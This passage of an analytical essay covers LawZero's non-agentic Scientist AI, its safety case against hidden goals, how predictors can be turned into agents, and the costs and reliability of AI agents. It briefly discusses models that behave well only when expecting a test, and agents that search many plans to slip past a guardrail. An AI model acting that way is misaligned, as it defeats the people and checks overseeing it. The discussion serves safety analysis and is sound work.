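Evidence from inside a model could in principle expose a system that behaves well only because it expects a test, but so far that evidence is imprecise. The same team could predict the model's next move through a maze from its internal activity 66 per cent of the time, but its next five moves only 7 per cent of the time. Guessing would get all five right about once in a thousand attempts, so the model does plan ahead to some extent. Finding a goal that nobody specified, however, is much harder than predicting a few moves through a maze.

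## Why some would build non-agentic AI despite the market

The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio accepts that competition pushes developers towards agents, and concludes that somebody must deliberately build non-agentic AI. In *Introducing LawZero*, he writes that competition between companies and between countries rewards speed without enough caution. According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, he started work on a safer system in spring 2024, after large AI companies had ignored an open letter he had supported, which asked them to pause for six months. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to develop a predictive model called Scientist AI.

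The case for building non-agentic AI depends on a powerful predictor being possible and useful, and on its makers having some way to keep it from becoming an agent. The case can hold even if predictors would lose to agents in an open market.

### What drives developers towards agents

In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues attribute the race towards very capable agents to profit, national security and the psychology of the people involved. Private capital pays for most AI research. They cite an estimate by Stuart Russell that human-level AI would have a present value of about 10 quadrillion dollars, which could justify far more investment than firms have made so far. Governments want military applications that give them an advantage over their adversaries. Bengio and colleagues compare this rivalry to the Cuban Missile Crisis, when the United States and the Soviet Union risked nuclear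 war for a strategic gain.

The psychological part concerns motivated reasoning, in which people believe what suits them. Developers may play down the danger because they want money, power or a good opinion of themselves. Bengio admits to having done this in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), an open letter to researchers, where he recalls telling himself that catastrophic risks were remote and that others would find solutions in time.

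Most of these motives explain a race for powerful AI of any kind. A drug company or an army would also pay for a predictor that was better than its rivals'. Bengio and colleagues say that competition selects for more autonomous systems, but they cite an earlier theoretical argument for this and offer no market evidence. Branwen's arguments about labour and delay partly explain why competition would favour agents in particular.

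Very few of the motives favour giving AI lasting goals. Some people would like AI to replace humanity, and others might give a system a drive to preserve itself because they want it to seem more human. Otherwise, the paper treats lasting goals as an unintended result of training. Bengio blames these unintended goals for the serious incidents of 2026, and thinks companies could keep the goals from arising by training their models differently.

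### How Scientist AI would work

LawZero's researchers think a system's agency depends on what it can do, how strongly it pursues goals, and how intelligent it is. In LawZero's summary of the design, they propose limiting the first two while increasing intelligence.

An ordinary language model learns to continue whatever people have written, including lies and threats. LawZero would begin by rewriting the training data to separate facts from people's claims, a process it calls contextualization. Direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven theorems go in as facts. Nearly everything else goes in as a record of who said it and when. For example, the claim that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards becomes the fact that the Flat Earth Society published this claim in 2025.

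The central component, the Predictor, takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, to which the Predictor might assign a probability of 0.05. A language model also computes probabilities, but for the words that might come next.

A second component, the Explainer, generates possible explanations of the data, and the Predictor estimates how likely each one is. Whenever a record shows that somebody claimed X, the Explainer has to include "X is true" as a possible explanation. Suppose a company announces that its new drug lowers blood pressure. Suppose also that one in five such drugs works, and that companies announce success for 90 per cent of the drugs that work and 30 per cent of those that don't. Out of 100 drugs, companies would announce success for 18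 that work and 24 that don't. The probability that this drug works is therefore 18/42, or about 43 per cent.

The system can then use the explanation to estimate how likely the drug is to pass an independent trial. If a working drug passes 80 per cent of the time and a useless one 10 per cent, the probability of a pass is 0.43 × 0.8 + 0.57 × 0.1, or about 0.40. A model trained to imitate company announcements would probably write that the drug works.

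The last part of the design is a training rule that LawZero calls consequence invariance. Developers score the Predictor only on how well it explains a fixed dataset. They may not reward it for anything its answers cause, or choose between trained versions by how each performed after release. LawZero illustrates the danger with a footballer on Brazil's team who predicts that Brazil will lose and then plays badly to make the prediction come true. The Predictor can still forecast the effects of an answer when asked, but its training does not reward it for favouring one effect over another.

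This rule is a commercial disadvantage. Software companies usually improve their products by observing what keeps customers satisfied, and LawZero could not choose a version of the Predictor that way.

Some forecasts also change the events they describe. If a trusted system announces that a bank will probably fail, depositors may withdraw their money and make it fail, but a forecast that the bank will survive could prove just as accurate. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues suggested asking the system to predict what would happen if it did not exist. The current design instead lets the surrounding software choose between forecasts that would each come true, using written criteria such as which one leads to less harm. The software is then choosing between outcomes, though an auditor can inspect the choice.

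### Withholding dangerous answers

A separate program, also called a scaffold, decides whether to release each answer. It uses the Predictor to estimate two more probabilities, that of a specified harm if the answer is released and that of the same harm if it is withheld. The program converts each probability p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a chosen threshold.

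LawZero imagines a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55 per cent chance that they would, and a 30 per cent chance that revealing this figure will lead to harm. If the risk of harm without the answer were 0.1 per cent, answering would raise the log-odds of harm from −6.9 to −0.8, and any threshold below 6 for this increase would block the answer.

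Doubling a small risk adds about 0.69 to its log-odds whether the risk starts at one in a thousand or one in a million, so a strict threshold would block even answers that add very little danger in absolute terms. The method also assumes that not answering is safe. This is reasonable for a question about toxins, but not for a system controlling a moving vehicle, where the designers would need to specify another safe response.

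### The 2026 safety case

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, make a formal argument that training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. They group all possible Predictors by training loss, which measures how far their answers are from the ideal ones. Let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and let C be the most by which training can multiply that share. Then

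probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

If at most one Predictor in a trillion is dangerous, and training can multiply this share by no more than a thousand, the probability that training produces a dangerous one is at most one in a billion. The inequality is simple algebra, but it is useful only if the initial share and the multiplier are both small. The researchers acknowledge that nobody can compute either directly in practice.

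The researchers expect R to be small because a serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, the Predictor checks the replies of a mental-health chatbot, and harming 100 users requires it to approve 100 dangerous replies to each of them. If each error independently had a 1 per cent chance of occurring, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The theorem does not assume independence, and the researchers give the figure only for a sense of scale. The figure may still understate the danger, because errors in a neural network often share a cause. A Predictor that misjudged how flattery affects vulnerable people could approve all 10,000 replies because of that one mistake.

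The researchers expect C to be small because nothing in training rewards harm, so training could favour dangerous Predictors only by coincidence. This is the more convincing half of the argument, and systems trained on human approval or success at tasks do differ in this respect. But the researchers concede that the network might hold beliefs the Explainer cannot put into words. They propose training many Predictors and searching for dangerous ones with similar losses. This search could refute the claim that R is small by finding many, but it could not prove the claim.

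The argument covers only hidden goals in the Predictor, not deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or the safety of agents that people build around the Predictor. It sets requirements for rewriting the training data but gives no finished method, and it leaves the main experiments to future work. LawZero has published no comparison of Scientist AI with leading agents on accuracy, cost or usefulness. It has published experiments on whether other developers' language models can detect noise added to their internal activity, but these do not test Scientist AI.

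### Whether such a predictor could compete

Evan Hubinger, Adam Jermyn and colleagues examined earlier how competitive predictors would be, in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023). They proposed using a pretrained language model purely as a predictor and choosing its input so that the most likely continuation would be useful. For instance, a user might supply the heading of a future research paper and have the model predict the text. They considered separately how hard such a system would be to build and how much it could do.

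The model they proposed was easy to build, because companies were already pretraining language models for other purposes. But they warned that if a user asked for work far beyond human ability, the model might reasonably predict that an AI, possibly a dangerous one, had written it, and produce what that AI would write. They therefore advised users to request only what people could plausibly have produced. This limit would put the model at a disadvantage against agents with superhuman abilities.

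Scientist AI estimates what is true instead of what somebody would write, so in principle it has no such ceiling. But it is harder to build, because the safety case rules out starting from a pretrained language model. LawZero therefore cannot reuse the industry's investment in those models and must prepare an enormous dataset of its own. Bengio and colleagues also suggest experiments that retrain an existing language model by their method. A company in a hurry might well sell that version, although the safety argument would not fully apply to it.

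### Three uses and who pays for them

Bengio and colleagues suggest three uses for Scientist AI. It could help human scientists by proposing hypotheses and designing experiments. It could serve as a guardrail that estimates the harm an agent's proposed action might do and blocks the action if the risk is too high. It could also help researchers build more intelligent AI without relying on agents.

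LawZero has announced no paying customers for any of these uses. Guardrails are the closest to a commercial product, since other companies already offer systems that judge without acting. *TypeSafe AI's Jev offers an alternative to LLMs* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a model released in September 2026 that evaluates statements for other software and does not chat. Its developer says it is 193 times faster and 445 times cheaper than conventional language models. *Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (Cyril, 2026) compares the model with guardrails from the software company Red Hat on safety, cost and speed. Buyers therefore have some reason to want a specialised judge, but these products do not depend on LawZero's training method and could take the market before Scientist AI is ready.

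Donors and governments have funded LawZero. The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand* reports an initial US$30 million from donors, followed by a grant from the Gates Foundation. In September 2026, Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million, according to LawZero (2026). *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Riehl, 2026) reports that the money will pay for a Berlin office and dedicated computing in Canada.

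### Turning a predictor into an agent

The main objection to building non-agentic AI is that anyone with access to a strong predictor can easily turn it into an agent. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged this problem in 2025. A user can ask the predictor what to do to achieve a goal, do it, and report what happened. A short program can automate this with a loop like a coding agent's, carrying out at each step the action the predictor rates most likely to lead to the goal.

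With 20 possible actions at each step, a job of 50 steps takes 1,000 predictions. If each prediction costs a tenth of a penny, the job costs £1. A program that used predictions this way would be Tallinn's "master" program from 2011 with a better predictor. Firms would have a reason to write it, because it would offer the same savings in labour and time that make agents attractive.

The resulting agent would be fully autonomous, but unlike an agent trained on outcomes, it would have its goal written in a line of the program that its owner could read and change. The goal would last only as long as the owner kept the program running. The objection therefore shows that a market supplied with predictors would still contain agents, but not that those agents would have hidden goals.

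LawZero's current research includes agentic extensions of the Predictor, according to its paper *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). Any action would come from separate code that people could audit, and the guardrail would check it. LawZero wants to supply autonomy this way without the training that might produce unintended goals.

But an agent of this kind is more likely to find the Predictor's mistakes than a person asking questions is. Suppose the Predictor wrongly passes one harmful plan in a thousand as safe. Someone who asks about a few plans will probably never encounter the mistake, but a program that generates 1,000 harmful plans while searching for the most effective one has a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one that passes. If harmful plans also tend to be effective, the program will often select one that passed. The safety case excludes such agents, so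 LawZero still has to show that its guardrail works when an agent searches through many plans.

### Keeping predictors from becoming agents

In response, LawZero could restrict access by keeping the model on its own computers, limiting the number of questions and refusing those that look like steps in a dangerous plan. This would stop many outsiders. But an agent's questions can look much like a manager's, and the Predictor keeps no memory of earlier questions, so the surrounding software would have to detect any pattern across them. Restrictions also would not stop an owner who wants an agent, or a rival who builds another predictor from the published research.

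Developers can sell predictors as checks on agents, and demand for these checks grows as firms use more agents, because there are more actions to check. Suppose one in 10,000 actions by a firm's agents causes a loss of £10,000, an average of £1 per action. A predictor that catches 80 per cent of these harmful actions saves the firm an average of 80p per action. If it also wrongly stops 1 per cent of all actions, and each false alarm takes £10 of staff time, false alarms cost an average of 10p per action. The firm should therefore be willing to pay up to 70p per check.

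Now suppose that nine tenths of the loss falls on other people. The guardrail saves the firm only 8p per action and still costs it 10p in false alarms, so the firm would not use it even if it were free. Demand for checks is therefore weakest where a firm's agents mainly endanger others. A good guardrail also makes agents safer to deploy, which may lead firms to deploy more of them. Selling guardrails is a plausible source of income for developers of predictors, but it won't keep agents rare.

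Public funding can pay for a predictor that has no customers. It also lets LawZero keep its rule against training on consequences, which a commercial developer might be tempted to relax. LawZero says it chose to be a non-profit to protect itself from both market and government pressure, but it now depends heavily on two governments whose aims go beyond safety. The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026), which named LawZero's work as a possible area of cooperation, describes an alliance to strengthen national AI capacity and reduce dependence on foreign technology. Governments with those aims may eventually want agents too. Even if grants pay for building Scientist AI, firms will still decide whether to use it.

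Rules could change that choice. Bengio and colleagues think that only global coordination can end a race in which each competitor gains by taking more risk, and they hope that a safe alternative would make agreement easier. If predictors supplied 80 per cent of the benefits of agents, a country that gave up agents would lose only the other 20 per cent, but that might include a decisive military or commercial advantage. Each country would therefore want proof that the others were complying. This would be hard to get, because anyone can turn a predictor into an agent with a short program run in private.

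Governments could regulate AI more easily when firms deploy it openly. A law could require an independent check before an agent moves large sums of money or changes a patient's treatment, as some laws already require a qualified person's approval. Such a law would create demand for guardrails even where most of the harm falls on outsiders. Regulators would still have to test whether the guardrails were reliable, or firms would buy the cheapest ones that technically complied.

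## Whether agents or tools are cheaper per finished task

Where no law requires human approval, a firm will usually choose the system that costs less per finished task. Besides the price of running the model, the firm may have to pay people to check an agent's work and redo what fails, and it bears the cost of mistakes that nobody catches in time.

### The break-even condition

Let T be the cost of having a person do a task with AI advice. An agent's attempt costs c, and checking it costs k. The checker accepts the attempt with probability p, which depends mainly on how long and difficult the task is. After a rejection, a person does the task from the start at cost T. Let q be the probability that an attempt contains a serious error and still passes the check, and let L be what such an error costs the firm, leaving out any harm to others. The agent's expected cost per finished task is then

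c + k + (1 − p)T + qL

This is less than T when

c + k + qL < pT

The right-hand side is the human labour the agent saves on average, and the left-hand side is what the firm pays to save it.

For a programming job that takes an hour, the engineer's time might cost $120 and AI advice $1, so T is $121. An agent's attempt costs $5, and ten minutes of checking costs $20. If the checker accepts 70 per cent of attempts, the agent saves an average of $84.70 of the engineer's $121. If 2 per cent of attempts contain an error that the checker misses, and each such error costs $500, the expected loss is $10 and the agent saves about $50 a task overall. If each error costs $5,000, the expected loss is $100 and the agent costs about $40 more than the engineer with AI advice. The two options cost the same when L, the cost of each missed error, is about $2,985.

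The attempt is the cheapest item in this example. Making the agent free would save only $5 a task, whereas if each missed error costs $5,000, halving the number of missed errors would save $50 a task.

Engineers make mistakes too, and if they make the same kind of error with probability r, the condition becomes c + k + (q − pr)L < pT. With r at 1 per cent, the break-even loss rises to about $4,590. With r at 3 per cent, the agent is cheaper however much an error costs, because it makes fewer errors than the engineer it replaces.

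A firm can also let the agent try again after a rejection. When L is $500, another attempt costs $35, including the check and the expected errors, so it is worthwhile if its chance of acceptance is above 35/121, or 29 per cent. Retrying makes sense if the first attempt failed by accident, but not if the agent can't do the task.

Dropping the check saves its $20 cost, plus an average of $36.30 for redoing rejected work. But if the checker was rejecting only bad work, the share of attempts that cause a loss rises from 2 to 32 per cent. Checking therefore saves money when an error costs more than about $188. The OpenAI team that made human review optional could do so because its errors were cheap to fix. If delays cost a firm money, it can add that cost to T and k.

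Lasting goals would be more likely to raise q than to lower any of these costs.

### What training costs

Developers also have to recover the cost of training. In pretraining, a model gets a correction at every token, because the text contains the token that came next. When developers reward a model only for completing a task, it may produce thousands or millions of tokens before it receives one pass-or-fail signal.

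Information theory measures this difference in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If a model passes with probability s, the verdict carries

−s log₂ s − (1 − s) log₂(1 − s)

bits. The most it can carry is one bit, when s is 0.5. When s is 0.01 it carries only 0.08, because failure was almost certain anyway.

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Oxford researcher Toby Ord estimates that each token provides about 3 bits of information for most of pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning provides at most one bit per attempt at a task. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 wrote more than 10,000 tokens per attempt, and an agent doing a task that takes a person an hour or two might write a million. If processing a million tokens cost $1, a dollar would buy about 3 million bits from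 prediction, at most 100 from the reasoning model's attempts, and at most one from the agent's.

As Ord acknowledges, these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and some bits are more useful than others. The exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board takes many bits to specify and is almost worthless, while the fact that an attempt failed is nearly always relevant to the task. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) builds on this point to reply that reinforcement learning can produce strong gains in as few as ten training steps, which is practically impossible with pretraining. Training a model to predict the text of its own successful attempts provides far more bits than the verdicts do, but works less well than rewarding success. According to the essay, this is because most of the extra bits concern wording that made no difference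 to the result.

According to the same essay, a model that never succeeds has almost nothing to learn from, so developers often prepare it for difficult tasks by training it further to predict examples of the behaviour they want. They therefore pay for a predictive model whether or not they go on to make an agent. Making the agent is commercially worthwhile only if the training that turns the model into one earns back its cost.

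Ord suspects that this further training also teaches narrower skills than pretraining does. DeepMind's Atari-playing programs became superhuman at individual games, but training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. Pretraining improved language models in thousands of subjects their developers did not have in mind. If Ord is right, developers must pay for outcome training separately in each field, and will start with fields where many customers need the same work.

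If extra training costs F and the system performs N tasks, the training adds F/N to the cost of each task. Spending $100 million on an agent that does 100 million coding jobs adds $1 to the cost of each job. A firm that spends $500,000 on an agent for 10,000 unusual jobs adds $50 to the cost of each, which would cancel the saving in the example above.

Researchers also disagree about how much models improve with more outcome training. Ord estimates in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that developers need 10,000 times more computing for reinforcement learning to match the gain from letting a model use 100 times more per answer. He based this largely on OpenAI's published charts for o1, an early reasoning model. On a mathematics contest, 100 times more computing per answer raised the score from about 20 to 80 per cent, while 100 times more training raised it only from about 33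 to 66 per cent.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, pointed out in its reply, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), that these charts have few data points and no numbers on the horizontal axis. It also cited a newer training method whose scores rose more than twice as fast with added computing as an older method's, though in much smaller experiments. If the rate also doubled in large models, 100 times more training would produce the same gain as 10,000 times more does in Ord's estimate.

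Epoch AI and Ord agree that outcome training helps largely by letting a model make good use of longer outputs. The developer pays for training once, but the longer outputs add to the cost of every task the agent attempts.

### What an attempt costs

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord estimated hourly rates for agents in December 2025, using data from METR, which measures the time horizons of AI systems. A system's time horizon is the time a skilled person takes to do tasks that the system completes at a given success rate, here 50 per cent. Ord divided the spending needed to reach each time horizon by its length in hours and compared the result with a software engineer's rate of $120 an hour.

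At their most economical task lengths, the agents cost from 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to $40 an hour for OpenAI's o3. Hourly costs rose steeply as tasks approached the limit of what a model could do. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its full time horizon of an hour and a half.

At those rates, GPT-5's attempt at a 45-minute task costs about $10 and saves half of the $90 labour cost, which leaves about $35 for checking and errors. Its attempt at a two-hour task costs $240 and saves only $120, so the firm loses money even if checking is free.

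Ord warns that the prices for OpenAI's models seem to have been estimates and could be several times too high. His method may also overstate the cost of a typical attempt. The spending limit has to cover the longest tasks a model completes, but he divides it by the task length at which the model succeeds only half the time.

The price of a given level of ability has also been falling by a factor of roughly five to ten a year, according to Epoch AI. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score, at roughly a third of the cost. Prices may be falling more slowly for real work, because developers get some of these savings by training small models to imitate large ones, and the small models do better on benchmarks than elsewhere. Even so, a task too expensive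 to give to an agent this year may be affordable next year.

Agents already cost only a few dollars per problem on scientific work. Ai2's *AstaBench update* (2026) reports tests on more than 2,400 research problems. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 58.0 per cent at an average of $3.54 per problem, and GPT-5.5 scored 52.9 per cent at $1.61. The best results in data analysis cost between 18 and 44 cents, while complete research projects cost much more. If the scores roughly match the share of work a buyer would accept, Opus is worth the extra $1.93 whenever paying a person to solve the problem would cost more than about $38. Most professional work costs more than that, so buyers have reason to choose the more expensive model. Average spending per attempt can therefore rise even as the price of each level of ability falls.

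Heavy use of agents can be expensive. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how the company's own researchers use coding agents. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The heaviest users reached $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). Eight hours of an engineer's time costs $960 at Ord's rate. The agents ran for a combined average of about 46 hours per researcher each day (5.7 eight-hour days), so they cost very roughly $50 per hour of running time.

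Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* shows how fast this spending has been growing. If it kept doubling for a year, the median researcher would be using nearly $10 million of AI a day, so the growth must slow down.

High spending is weak evidence that agents are cheaper per finished task. OpenAI presumably runs its own models for less than it charges customers, and its researchers have little reason to economise if the company pays. They also complained to interviewers about "AI slop". But The Rundown AI also reports a survey of 101 people in which the median respondent said they would give up 40 per cent of their team for three months' access to frontier agents. This is only a stated preference, but it suggests that users value agents far more than the complaints alone would imply.

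In the same study, agents completed an estimated 46 per cent of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. A person paid $120 an hour would cost $360 for a three-hour task, so a firm could spend up to 0.46 × $360, or $166, on the agent's attempt, checking its work and the expected cost of errors. For a six-hour task, the limit is 0.35 × $720, or $252. A firm can therefore spend more per attempt on longer tasks, even though agents fail at them more often. But researchers chose which tasks to delegate, so the success rates could be lower for the rest of their work.

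### The price of an answer

Some tasks are finished once someone has the right answer. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave five AI agents 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. A world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less without AI. The agents could search the literature and write programs, and the researchers graded only their final answers. The table covers the four agents with comparable cost figures. The last column assumes that an expert's day costs $960 and that identifying which answers are wrong costs nothing.

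| Agent's model | Cost per problem | Right answers | Cost per right answer | Cost per problem if an expert redoes the wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $2.33 | 49 of 50 | $2.37 | $22 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.81 | 46 of 50 | $5.23 | $82 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $1.90 | 34 of 50 | $2.79 | $309 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | $0.75 | 27 of 50 | $1.39 | $442 |

DeepSeek's model is the cheapest per right answer, but it costs about twenty times as much as Astra when the cost of having an expert redo its failures is included. Each agent attempted the problems only once with these tools, so small differences in the scores mean little.

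Finding wrong answers is expensive outside a test. Chandra and colleagues had experts' solutions to compare with, but they still marked several of Astra's correct answers as errors before finding subtle mistakes in the experts' work. If a physicist has to repeat a day's calculation to check an answer, k is $960, about 400 times the cost of the attempt, and the agent saves nothing. Running a second model costs only a few dollars more, but two models that agree may have made the same mistake.

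The few dollars also pay for only one stage of research. Chandra and colleagues note that physicists must first choose a worthwhile question and turn it into a calculation, and that agents are still bad at switching to an easier problem when the original is too hard.

These systems worked as agents while they calculated, but their output was advice. A physicist who reads the answer and decides how to use it is using the system as a tool in Karnofsky's sense, at the same price. A tool can therefore be as cheap as an agent when the product is an answer.

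Better advice also reduces T, the cost of doing the task with a person in charge. If it cut the engineer's hour to 15 minutes, T would fall from $121 to $31, and the agent would save an average of $21.70 in labour, less than the $25 for its attempt and the check. The engineer would then be cheaper even if errors cost nothing. Better models may also raise p and make checking easier, which would favour the agent, so progress in AI can make either option cheaper than the other.

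### Where each cost dominates

Different terms decide the comparison in different kinds of work.

| Kind of work | Most important cost | System likely to be cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis and code with good automated tests | Human labour, pT | Agent |
| Very long projects near the limit of a model's ability | The attempt, c | Tool at first, perhaps an agent as prices fall |
| Original research and legal opinions | Checking, k | Tool, unless there is a quick way to check |
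| Large payments and changes to live systems | Undetected errors, qL | Tool, or an agent with strict limits |
| Rare, specialised jobs | Extra training, F/N | Tool based on a general model |

The balance can differ between tasks even within one company. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but only 25 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). If these success rates applied to the one-hour job above, the firm would have about $71 left to cover undetected errors at the higher rate and $5 at the lower.

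The cost of checking also depends on the form of the work. A computer can check a formal proof, but mathematicians have to read an ordinary manuscript line by line. In October 2026 OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results, with formal versions of many of the proofs. The Rundown AI reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Firms can therefore make agents cheaper to use by asking for work in a form that software can check.

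They can also limit L directly. If an agent can pay invoices of up to $2,000 alone but needs a person to approve larger payments, a single wrong payment costs less than the $2,985 at which the agent in the example stops being worthwhile.

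## How far reliability limits what is delegated

An agent working alone can ruin a task with one uncorrected mistake, so a longer task gives it more chances to fail. Suppose each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time, failures are independent, and any failure spoils the result. The agent would then complete a 10-step task about 90 per cent of the time, but a 100-step task only about 37 per cent of the time. To complete the 100-step task 90 per cent of the time, it could fail at only about one step in 950.

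When a person uses a tool and corrects each step before starting the next, mistakes take time to fix but don't accumulate. An agent's mistakes accumulate over the task, so p, the acceptance rate in the break-even condition, falls as tasks get longer.

### A half-life for agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, counting the minutes a skilled person would need. Statisticians call this a constant hazard rate, and radioactive atoms decay in the same way. The agent's 50 per cent time horizon, h, is then its half-life, and its chance of completing a task of length t is

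S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

An agent with a 10-hour horizon completes half of its 10-hour tasks and a quarter of its 20-hour tasks. Ord uses this to explain why an agent that can do one day's work is less likely to complete two. An agent with a 50 per cent chance of completing Monday's work has only a 25 per cent chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The longest task that the agent completes with probability p is h × ln p / ln 0.5, where h is the length of task it completes half the time. For the 10-hour agent, this gives about 3.2 hours at 80 per cent success and 9 minutes at 99 per cent. A buyer who can tolerate at most one failure in a hundred can therefore give this agent only jobs of about 9 minutes or less.

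Ord tested the idea on METR's results for 170 tasks, mostly in software and AI research, and found that it fitted about as well as METR's own curve. That curve has a second adjustable number, β, which sets how gradually success declines:

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Later results fit a constant hazard less well. A constant hazard implies that the 80 per cent horizon is 0.32 times the 50 per cent horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the two were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. For GPT-5, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports 25 minutes and 2 hours 17 minutes, a ratio of 0.18. The table shows how much this matters for an agent with a 10-hour horizon.

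| Required success rate | Longest task, constant hazard | Longest task, METR's curve with GPT-5's ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 80% | 3.2 hours | 1.8 hours |
| 90% | 1.5 hours | 40 minutes |
| 99% | 9 minutes | 2 minutes |

Compared with a constant hazard, success on METR's curve falls sooner on short tasks but more slowly on long ones, so the same agent would complete 24 per cent of 40-hour tasks rather than 6 per cent. But Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* points out that METR reads both horizons off one fitted curve, so the ratio between them partly reflects METR's choice of curve. Both figures in the bottom row are extrapolations. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives no 99 per cent horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

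METR's newest horizons are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If a working week here means 40 hours at 50 per cent success, the two curves put the 99 per cent horizon at 35 minutes and 9 minutes. That horizon would need another six to eight doublings to reach 40 hours, which would take about two to two and a half years if the trend continues and the curve keeps its shape. On this evidence, a demand for high reliability delays delegation by a few years but does not rule it out.

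Very long time horizons are hard to measure. METR described figures above 16 hours as unreliable on its previous set of tasks. It had measured human completion times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks in that set (METR, 2026).

### Bad luck or hard tasks

An agent with a 50 per cent success rate might fail half its attempts at every task, or it might always succeed at half the tasks and always fail at the rest. In the first case, a firm can try again. In the second, the firm should find out which tasks the agent can do and delegate only those.

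On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, an essay by a METR researcher, describes a similar pattern for Claude Opus 4.6, which solved 14 of 19 software tasks of more than eight hours at least some of the time, but only four reliably.

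Differences between tasks also make the shape of the curve hard to interpret. Suppose an agent has a half-life of eight hours on easy tasks and one hour on hard tasks, and a test contains equal numbers of each. Its average success rate is 38 per cent on four-hour tasks and 25 per cent on eight-hour tasks. If every task had the same constant hazard, the eight-hour rate would be the square of the four-hour rate, about 15 per cent. The agent therefore seems to become less likely to fail as it goes on, although its hazard is constant within each task.

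In 2026 Ord gave up the assumption that agents fail at a constant rate during a task, and concluded that the rate declines. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that horizon curves cannot establish such a decline. A curve like GPT-5's can arise when the failure rate is constant within each task, and even when it rises.

Repeated attempts at the same task are more informative. The ordinary horizon is the task length at which a single run succeeds half the time. If all tasks of the same length were equally hard and the risk of failure were constant over time, the length at which four runs all succeed half the time would be a quarter of that horizon. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which the four-run length was shorter than the ordinary horizon by a factor of only about 2.3 to 2.4. Failures are therefore concentrated in particular tasks, which helps a firm that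 keeps records of what its agents can do.

The simple model also assumes that a step is equally hard in a short task and a long one. Zhao tested this in four experiments with two open reasoning models, giving each model a short and a long version of the same problem and comparing its accuracy on the first steps, which both versions shared. Accuracy on these steps was always lower in the long version, which had twice as many steps. Much of the effect came from the longer lists the models had to consult. The tasks were artificial, but the result suggests that dividing a long job into short ones can make each step more reliable.

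### Recovering from mistakes

Ord explains the constant hazard by treating a task as a chain of subtasks, where failing any one of them fails the whole task. But a coding agent can run a test, find its mistake and repair it. If an agent makes a mistake in 1 per cent of steps, its chance of completing 100 steps is 37 per cent without repairs and 90 per cent if it repairs nine mistakes out of ten.

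This kind of repair lowers the hazard but leaves it constant. The hazard varies when the chance of repair depends on how far the agent has got. For example, a test at the end of a project may expose an early error, while an unnoticed error can spoil everything built on it.

Frequent tests also let an agent retry one part without losing its work on the others. Suppose a project has ten parts, and the agent gets each one right 80 per cent of the time. It completes all ten in one pass only 11 per cent of the time. If a reliable test checks each part and the agent gets up to three independent attempts at each, each part succeeds 99.2 per cent of the time and the whole project 92 per cent. Better tests can therefore let a firm delegate more even if the model doesn't improve.

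People may be better than agents at recovering from mistakes. The human testers in METR's original data succeeded on about half of tasks that took an hour and a half. If their risk of failure had been constant for each minute of work, they would have succeeded on about 0.4 per cent of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20 per cent. Ord suggests that they may have been better at correcting failed subtasks, though combining people of different ability in one curve would also make success fall more slowly on longer tasks.

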